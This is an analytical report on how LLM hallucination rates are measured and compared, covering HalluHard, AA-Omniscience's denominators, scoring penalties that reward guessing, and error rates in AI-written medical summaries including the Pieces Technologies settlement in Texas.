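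Because the extraction step collects only cited claims, a false statement without a citation does not count toward the HalluHard rate, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have counted the whole answer as a hallucination. A supplier could therefore lower its rate by citing sources only for its safest claims. A ceiling based on this judge would need a minimum number of cited claims per answer, or a separate check of the uncited ones.

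Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole answer instead. It looks for nonexistent packages, faulty installation commands, and calls to nonexistent functions or options, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the Python library pandas. If it finds one such error, the whole answer counts as a hallucination.

### Results with and without web search

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per domain. In programming, they judged 600 answers per model. The table shows the two models, released in late 2025, that they tested both with and without search.

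| Domain | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (share of claims) | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers (share of claims) | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines (share of claims) | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming (share of answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
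| Published average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search greatly lowered hallucination rates on research papers and medical guidelines, but rates rose by two or three points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on programming. The legal increase could easily be due to chance. When the researchers ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three randomness settings, its legal rates were 67.7, 64.6 and 69.4 percent, with no clear trend. Swings of that size are plausible because the claims come from only 100 conversations, and claims from the same conversation tend to share errors. Testing 1,500 such claims therefore gives a less precise estimate than testing 1,500 unrelated ones.

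The published average weights four domains equally, but the rates for the three citation domains are claim-level and the programming rate is output-level. On the citation domains alone, Opus with search averages 30.6 percent and GPT-5.2 with search 45.7 percent, a gap of 15 points. The gap in the published average is only 8 points because GPT-5.2 did much better than Opus on programming.

Whether errors are counted per answer or per claim also affects how far each figure is from a ceiling. GPT-5.2 got 15.8 percent of its programming answers wrong. If each answer contained ten commands, imports and function calls on average, and errors were independent, about 1.7 percent of those items would be wrong, which would pass a 2 percent ceiling at the claim level. Opus with search got 33.0 percent of its legal claims wrong. With five claims per answer and independent errors, about 86 percent of its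 answers would contain at least one wrong claim. That figure would be lower if the errors were concentrated in fewer answers, but it could not fall below 33 percent.

For the same reason, the 33.0 percent for Opus is not comparable with the 33 percent for Westlaw's tool in 2024, even though many of the questions are the same. The Westlaw figure is a share of answers. HalluHard also adds follow-up questions and counts a wrong page number as a hallucination, so the two studies do not show whether chatbots have overtaken the legal tools.

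### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues report source failures and content failures separately for the research questions. Search reduced GPT-5.2's source failures from 28.1 to 6.4 percent of claims and its content failures from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. With search, Opus's source failures fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent and its content failures from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. In relative terms, source failures fell by about four fifths for both models, while content failures fell by 30 percent for GPT-5.2 and 65 percent for Opus.

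These figures overlap because a claim with a faulty source almost always fails on content too. Subtracting the source failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the share of claims whose cited source is real but does not support them.

| Model, research questions | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source exists but does not support the claim (calculated) | Claim supported (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
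| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited many more real sources, and the proportion of those that failed to support the claim fell from about two thirds to half. Because the model cited more real sources, the share of all claims with a real but unsupportive source hardly changed. Someone who checked only whether the references were real would see the error rate drop from 28 to 6 percent and miss the 46 percent of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them.

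The difference between the two models may come partly from what they cite. Opus cited more encyclopedias and similar reference works, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have described papers without reading them in full. If so, the lower rate for Opus reflects easier sources as well as more careful reading, and a researcher who needs citations to original papers might not benefit from that lower rate.

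Neither model would meet a 2 percent ceiling even if it covered only source failures. Both would have to cut their source-failure rates by a little over two thirds. The same ceiling is further off for unsupported content, where Opus would have to cut its rate by more than nine tenths.

### Later turns, rare facts and invented ones

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in every domain except programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Between 4 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. For Opus 4.5, only 10 of 256 reappeared, so repeated references cannot explain much of the rise for that model. Follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details, which would raise the rate even if earlier errors had no influence. A tester could separate these two causes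 by asking the same follow-up questions in new conversations.

The rate fell in programming conversations, apparently because they moved from broad requests to small fixes, which leave less room for invented functions. A test with single questions can therefore underestimate the rate for legal or medical conversations and overestimate it for programming ones.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on abstention, with 350 short questions. Some asked for obscure facts about real things, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery or the identifier of a paper with six citations. Others used the same wording to ask about paintings and papers that do not exist. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate on the real ones. The researchers suggest that training data usually contains some trace of a real painting but none of an invented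 one, and that this trace encourages the model to guess.

A low hallucination rate on invented items therefore does not guarantee a low rate on rare facts. Invented items are not always easier, though. The models Dasu and colleagues tested wrote code for nonexistent npm packages 94 percent of the time. An adversarial test set needs both kinds of item, with a separate rate for each.

GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining on average, but the GPT-5.2 result suggests this is not true of every model.

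### What disagreement means for a rate near 2 percent

To check their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates independently assess the claims in ten answers to research questions. This took each of them about ten hours. The comparison covers about 120 claims.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
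| HalluHard judge and the people's consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard judge did best on content, but it beat SAFE by about seven claims and the OpenAI model by about four. With so few claims from only ten answers, the ranking of the three judges is uncertain. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the HalluHard judge's legal verdicts and agreed with 94 percent on sources and 86 percent on content. The reviewer saw each verdict before deciding, which may have raised the agreement.

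When the true hallucination rate is near 2 percent, the measured rate depends mainly on how often the judge wrongly flags supported claims, because nearly all the claims are supported. The table assumes the judge catches 90 percent of the unsupported claims.

| Supported claims wrongly flagged | Measured rate if the true rate is 0% | Measured rate if the true rate is 2% | Flagged claims that are really unsupported, at a true rate of 2% |
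|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 16% |

If the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of supported claims, nearly three quarters of the claims it flags are false alarms when the system's true hallucination rate is exactly 2 percent. The tester can correct for this with a formula if they know how often the judge flags supported claims and how often it misses unsupported ones.

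Overall agreement doesn't show how often the judge wrongly flags supported claims. If three quarters of the 120 claims were unsupported, about the rate for GPT-5.2 without search, only 30 would be supported. The judge disagreed with people on about 15 claims. If half of those were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the supported claims. If nearly all were missed hallucinations, its false-alarm rate could be close to zero. To tell these cases apart, a tester would need a large sample of claims that people had confirmed as supported.

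The published examples include both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances by the judge. It rejected a correct citation to a federal appeals case because it could not confirm the page numbers online. It rejected another because the article ended on page 645, not 644, although a human annotator had accepted the citation. It also accepted a claim that a trademark decision set out a general rule about puns, though a human reader found that the claim overstated what the court had written.

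Replacing the judge with people would not solve the problem, because the two postgraduates disagreed on 7.5 percent of the content verdicts. They disagreed mainly because one wanted the source to use the claim's specific terms, while the other accepted a clear statement of the same idea. If the same grader was stricter every time, their rates for the same answers would differ by 7.5 points, nearly four times a 2 percent ceiling. Before testing against such a ceiling, a buyer would have to define in writing how close a paraphrase must be and whether a wrong page number counts as an error. The graders would then need to practice on sample claims until they disagreed on well under 2 percent of them.

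## AA-Omniscience: how declining to answer changes the rate

How much declining questions lowers a hallucination rate depends on the denominator. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 percent of the questions correctly and about 22 percent wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 69 percent, because the benchmark divides wrong answers by only the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Anyone setting a ceiling therefore has to specify the denominator and also set a minimum rate of useful answers.

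### How the benchmark works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, released the benchmark in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, filtered them for difficulty using the results of models from many developers, and revised or removed ambiguous ones.

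Models answer questions from memory, without web search. In one question, they must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. According to their prompt, admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then gives each answer one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | Matches the reference answer | 24.8 |
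| Partially correct (p) | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect (i) | Differs in meaning from the reference answer | 28.0 |
| Not attempted (a) | Admits ignorance or asks for more context | Not certain without checking a table |

Two measures follow from the number of answers with each grade:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100, if every answer is wrong, to 100, if every answer is right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* fairly describes a high rate as a sign of overconfidence, not ignorance.

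The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate divides incorrect answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals to answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* instead defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports 54 percent accuracy and a rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142 percent. Under the actual formula, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40 percent of all questions wrongly.

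The grading instructions in the 2025 paper also contradict each other on numbers. Under them, the grader should accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is 100 million, but mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. Such cases hardly matter when rates range from 26 to 88 percent, but they could decide whether a system meets a 2 percent ceiling.

### Version 1.1 and its results

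Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. The company also uses a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, and calls the index the "Net Score". Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

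In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59%* | 4.6%* | 37%* | 11% |
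| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22%* | 10%* | 69%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 or less | under 50%* | 2% to 4%* | about half or more* | 4% |

Fable is in third place with a net score of 46, so Argon's net score (c − i) must be 46 percent or less. With a hallucination rate of 4 percent, Argon can have answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly. It has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, but it leaves about half the questions or more without a full answer.

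Carbon has the best net score, but its hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless describes Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate. According to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Google says Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. Google's result and Carbon's higher hallucination rate could both be right, because Artificial Analysis tests short answers from memory, while Google may have counted claims in longer work with documents. A buyer can't tell from either result which model would make fewer errors on their own questions.

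### Three denominators for the same answers

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a simpler example from SimpleQA. On that test, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22 percent of the questions right and 26 percent wrong, and declines 52 percent. An older model, o4-mini, gets 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declines 1 percent. The wrong answers from gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini are 26 and 75 percent of all questions, 54 and 76 percent of the questions each model attempted, and 33 and 99 percent of the questions each model didn't get right.

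| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly (the AA-Omniscience formula) | 33% | 99% |

Wrong answers as a share of all questions give the chance that someone who asks a question gets a wrong answer. This is also the usual output-level rate, since an abstention is an output. Wrong answers as a share of questions answered show how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. By that measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini is still wrong more than half the time, so its abstentions have made its answers only moderately more reliable than o4-mini's. The AA-Omniscience formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the correct one.

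The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26 percent, while Grok 4 had 39 percent accuracy and a rate of 64 percent. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly, which is 58 percent of its fully right or wrong answers. The corresponding share for Grok 4 is 50 percent, so a user who received an answer had slightly more reason to trust it if it came from Grok 4.

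Whoever picks the questions can lower some of these rates without changing the model. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini was given 100 SimpleQA questions, with the results above, and a tester then added 900 others.

| Test set | Share of all questions | Share of questions answered | Share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| With 900 easy questions, all answered correctly | 2.6% | 2.7% | 33% |
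| With 900 impossible questions, all declined | 2.6% | 54% | 2.7% |

Easy questions don't dilute the AA-Omniscience rate, which makes it useful for comparing models. But the formula has a serious flaw as the basis for a ceiling, because a model's rate can rise when it learns more answers. If Fable correctly answered half of the questions it now declines or answers only partially, and made no new errors, its accuracy would rise from 68 to 73 percent. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69 to 81 percent, because the same number of errors would be divided by fewer questions. Even a system that got 99 percent of questions right and 1 percent wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

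The share of answered questions that a system gets wrong is the best of the three rates for setting a ceiling. Its denominator excludes refusals, and it falls when the system gives more correct answers. A tester can still lower it by choosing easy questions, so the buyer has to fix the mix of questions in advance.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while an abstention scores none, so guessing raises the expected score even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

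"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a question about the birthday of Adam Kalai, its first author, which asked for a date only if the model knew it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on an accuracy benchmark, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still place "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The researchers doubt that more hallucination tests will help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. On SimpleQA, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy by 24 percent to 22, although it makes almost three times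 as many errors. If each error lost a model one point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that benchmark scores are the main reason models guess. Developers face much the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates differ widely. At launch, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 81 percent, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had 26 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 88 percent in 2025, and Argon has 4 percent on the revised questions. The new questions may explain some of that fall, but hardly all of it. Developers can evidently train models to abstain while accuracy benchmarks remain common, though they may have had little reason to do so before.

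Artificial Analysis has partly done what the researchers want. Its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the share of non-hallucinated responses a weight of 5 percent. But because the second component uses the flawed denominator, a model can lose points by improving. In the example where Fable learns more answers and makes no new errors, the two components' combined contribution to its score would fall from about 8.4 to 8.2 points.

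### The penalty that matches 98 percent confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

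L = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only above this confidence | Points lost per error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 98% | 49 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75 percent confidence, but its own formula gives 3.

AA-Omniscience deducts one point per error, so a model maximizes its score by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent sure, far below the 98 percent that a 2 percent ceiling implies. A good net score is therefore not evidence that a model could meet that ceiling. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point, which would lower the threshold for answering to one third.

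If each error loses 49 points, a model needs more than 49 correct answers per error to score above zero. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon would score about −165 per 100 questions and Fable about −1,010, so both would score higher if they declined every question.

A 98 percent confidence threshold is stricter than a 2 percent ceiling on the error rate among answers given, because the threshold applies to each answer and the ceiling applies to their average. Suppose a system is 99.5 percent sure of 900 answers and 85 percent sure of another 100, and its confidence is accurate. Its expected errors are 4.5 in the first group and 15 in the second, or 1.95 percent of all 1,000 answers, which is just under the ceiling. With the 49-point penalty, the system would score better by withholding the 100 doubtful answers, leaving 4.5 expected errors. A buyer who wants every answer to be at least 98 percent reliable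 therefore needs the threshold.

The threshold works only if a model's confidence is accurate. A model that is right 90 percent of the time when it claims 98 percent confidence will break a 2 percent ceiling even though it appears to follow the rule. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by asking the same questions with different stated thresholds and seeing whether accuracy and errors change as they should. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their argument published in *Nature*, calls tests that state the penalty "open rubric" evaluations. AA-Omniscience only partly fits this description, since the prompt in the 2025 paper encourages abstention but doesn't mention the size of the penalty. A model that followed the prompt by answering only when it was at least 90 percent confident would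 score lower than one that answered at 51 percent.

The right penalty also depends on how much harm an error does. With a deduction of 49 points, one wrong answer cancels 49 correct ones, which may be reasonable for drug doses but far too harsh for film trivia. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties based on real harm would be impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm varies with the problem and the user. The buyer of a particular system can estimate the harm more easily because they only need to consider one setting.

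### A lower bound that abstention escapes

Models would make errors even if no benchmark rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove this for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a large body of text. The proof assumes that this text contains no errors.

It compares generating answers with a simpler task, sorting proposed answers into valid and invalid ones. Any base model can do the sorting: accept an answer if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and reject it otherwise. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

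error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers / invalid answers) − δ

The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to the accepted answers as a group and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small because a model with a large gap could fit the text better by adjusting its probabilities.

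Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the chance that the next question concerns a fact that does not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with 99 percent probability, is

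error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20 percent and δ at zero, the bound is about 19 percent for a billion examples but under 8 percent for a million. The simple rule is therefore accurate only for very large training sets.

A model can escape the lower bound on errors by abstaining, which increases δ. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed list of answers and declines everything else. Both imitate the training text poorly, so δ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. Training after the first stage can push a model in the same direction. OpenAI likewise says in its post that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

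The bound therefore does not rule out a 2 percent ceiling for a finished product, but it suggests that the product must look up obscure facts or decline to answer in order to meet one. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because an accuracy benchmark still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

The theory has other limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only by the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper adds prompts and abstentions and separates valid answers from errors, but it still treats an answer with one falsehood the same as an answer with ten. That suits a ceiling on the share of answers that contain an error, but not one on the share of claims that are false.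 Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can express doubt in ways their three categories miss, such as hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question.

### A minimum rate of useful answers

Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model that declined every question would have scored zero on their index and ranked fourth of 36 at launch. None of the models did this, and the most cautious one still attempted 42 percent of the questions. But a supplier who has to meet a 2 percent ceiling has a much stronger reason to make a system decline than a developer competing on a public leaderboard.

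The minimum should count correct answers rather than attempts. In AA-Omniscience, an answer of "25" when the correct answer is 24.8 counts as an attempt but not as an error, so a system that had to attempt 80 percent of the questions could meet that target with vague answers. The minimum should also apply only to questions that have an answer, since declining is the right response to the others.

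Suppose a test has 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions. The buyer requires that at most 2 percent of the answers given are wrong and that the system correctly answers at least 70 percent of the answerable questions, or 560.

| System | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Wrong share of answers given | Correct share of answerable questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines almost everything | 100 | 0 | 0% | 12.5% | Fails the minimum |
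| Guesses when unsure | 640 | 60 | 8.6% | 80% | Fails the ceiling |
| Declines when unsure | 590 | 10 | 1.7% | 74% | Passes |

The 70 percent is only an illustration. A buyer can base the real figure on the consequences of a refusal, such as the time an employee needs to find the answer elsewhere. If the system declines so often that these searches take more time than it saves, it is not worth buying at any hallucination rate.

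Carbon's results show how hard it is to meet both the 2 percent ceiling and the 70 percent minimum on hard questions. Excluding partial answers, about 7 percent of its answers are wrong. To reach 2 percent, it would have to turn roughly three quarters of its errors into abstentions without losing any correct answers. In practice, a model that becomes more cautious also withholds some correct answers, even when it uses a method that guarantees an error rate through abstention. Carbon starts with 59 percent of its answers correct, so it would fail the 70 percent minimum however cautious it became.

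## Medical summaries: advertised rates, measured rates and the choice of a ceiling

A wrong statement in a medical note can change a patient's treatment, so hospitals need to read the advertised error rates of note-writing software carefully. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI-written hospital summaries, claimed fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 until the attorney general of Texas challenged the figure in 2024. In a large study of consultation notes checked by hand, 1.47 percent of sentences were hallucinated. That rate is below a 2 percent ceiling, though probably about a third of the notes contained a hallucination. A ceiling of 2 percent of notes, rather than sentences, could still be too lenient or needlessly strict, depending on how serious the errors are and how many of them clinicians correct.

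### What Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies makes software that summarizes a hospital patient's electronic record in about 100 words, according to the trade publication Hospital Management. In August 2023, the company announced that the software had written more than 1 million summaries for more than 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1 percent (Pieces Technologies, 2023). Three months later, the company's *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023) reported an observed rate below 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000.

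The company did not explain this hundredfold drop in either announcement. The software may have improved, or the company may have changed how it counted. A misplaced percent sign could also account for it, since the August announcement gave the rate in one place as "<.001", which is 0.1 percent if read as a proportion.

By 2024, the company was advertising a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001 percent and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal. The 2023 announcements contain no definition of a severe hallucination and no mention of a separate critical class.

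The chief executive spoke of errors per million summaries, so the rate is probably a share of summaries. The risk to each patient is higher, because the August figures imply about 14 summaries per patient. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.1 percent would leave about 1.4 percent of patients with at least one summary containing a severe hallucination. That share would be lower if the software tended to repeat the same mistake across a patient's summaries.

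### The agreement with Texas

The Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with Pieces on 18 September 2024 in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The office alleged that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were supplying patient data to the software. The announcement gives no error rate of its own, so the case does not establish how often the summaries were wrong.

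Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The company said that the agreement concerned only its reporting of hallucination rates, not the safety of its products. It also said that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk, and that it had spent several years building its own. This is a reasonable explanation for using a private classification, but the definitions then matter more to a buyer, who can't look them up anywhere else.

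The agreement runs for five years and imposes no fine, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). When Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and "the method, procedure, or any other process" it used to calculate the result, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations, risks and likely misuses of its products.

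WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that Pieces may hire an independent auditor whose findings support its claims instead of disclosing the definition and method. An audit protects a buyer against a false count but not an unsuitable definition. An auditor could confirm that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contained a severe hallucination under the company's own rules, but a hospital would still not know whether a wrong drug dose counted as severe. To compare suppliers, a hospital needs both the definition and the audit.

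The agreement also has its own definition of a hallucination, which Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes as an output that is "incorrect or misleading". A claim that the patient's record doesn't support might not qualify if it is true.

### Evidence for a rate of 1 in 100,000

To support its claim with 95 percent confidence, Pieces would need about 300,000 reviewed summaries with no severe hallucinations, because a system with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would produce none in that many summaries only about 5 percent of the time. The August 2023 claim of less than 0.1 percent would require only about 3,000 reviewed summaries.

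Pieces had written enough summaries for 300,000 reviews, with more than 5.4 million by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare. However, in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary, Clinical Trials Arena reports. At that pace, 300,000 reviews would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. A 100-word summary should be quicker to check, although the reviewer still has to search the patient's record. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours.

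Pieces used a less labor-intensive procedure, which a spokesperson described to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The company selected summaries at random, and a second AI system compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged summaries.

This procedure makes a sample of 300,000 feasible, but the physicians see only what the second system flags. If it catches half of all severe hallucinations, the measured rate is half the true rate, and 300,000 summaries with no confirmed case support only a claim that the true rate is at most 2 in 100,000. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) calls it uncertain whether general hallucination detectors work in medicine and notes that hallucinations are hard to study because they are rare. To test its detector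 despite this rarity, a company could insert known severe errors into summaries and count how many the detector flags.

### 1.47 percent of sentences, perhaps a third of notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to turn transcripts of doctor–patient conversations into clinical notes. They worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. Two doctors from a pool of 50 read every sentence and compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

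A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was missing from the note. The doctors called either kind of error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentences in the notes | Sentences in the transcripts |
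| Errors | 191 of 12,999 (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note (calculated) | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note (calculated) | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage, because the two have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues correctly emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A ceiling on hallucinations alone would leave out most of the major errors in these notes.

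An average note had about 29 sentences. If 1.47 percent of sentences are hallucinated and the errors are independent, about 35 percent of notes contain at least one. The share would be lower if the errors were clustered, but it could hardly fall to 2 percent, because nine of the 450 notes would then have to contain all the hallucinations, about 21 sentences each. Limiting the ceiling to major hallucinations would not be enough either, since about 17 percent of notes would contain at least one if those errors were independent.

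The 1.47 percent figure also combines 450 notes from 18 experiments, so it is not the rate of any one system. The experiments had 25 notes each and mostly used the same mock consultations. The total apparently includes one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves and another in which the model had to repair a note that already contained errors. One unsuccessful experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Without it, the rate would be about 1.1 percent, assuming notes of equal length.

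Some of the hallucinations would be hard to notice in a finished note. In 56 cases, the note negated something established in the conversation. Asgari and colleagues considered these the most worrying, because a later reader who sees contradictory statements can't tell which is true. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which lists the next steps for colleagues and patients.

### The effect of the prompt

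Asgari and colleagues changed the model's instructions between experiments. The table shows five versions, each tested on 25 notes.

| Version | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 9, of which 4 major | 138, of which 24 major |
| New template and more detailed style rules (experiment 8) | 1 major, plus minor ones | 84, of which 10 major |
| Model lists the facts before writing the note (experiment 5) | 54, of which 25 major | 235, of which 47 major |
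| Output in fixed data fields (experiment 6) | 4 | 191, of which 61 major |
| Fixed data fields with style rules and set headings (experiment 11) | 3, of which 2 major | 54, none major |

The fact-listing step was meant to make the notes more precise, but hallucinations rose sixfold compared with experiment 3. That increase is far too large to be chance, and it shows why a supplier should repeat a test after changing a prompt, even if the model stays the same. The elimination of major omissions between experiments 6 and 11 is also convincing. The new instructions included listing every important negative finding, such as the absence of a fever.

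The fall from four major hallucinations in experiment 3 to one in experiment 8 is weaker evidence. If the two prompts were equally good, at most one of the five errors would fall in experiment 8 about 19 percent of the time. Experiment 8 also made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped. It dropped the line telling the model that every decision was "life or death", changed the template and added rules on medicines, allergies and missing information.

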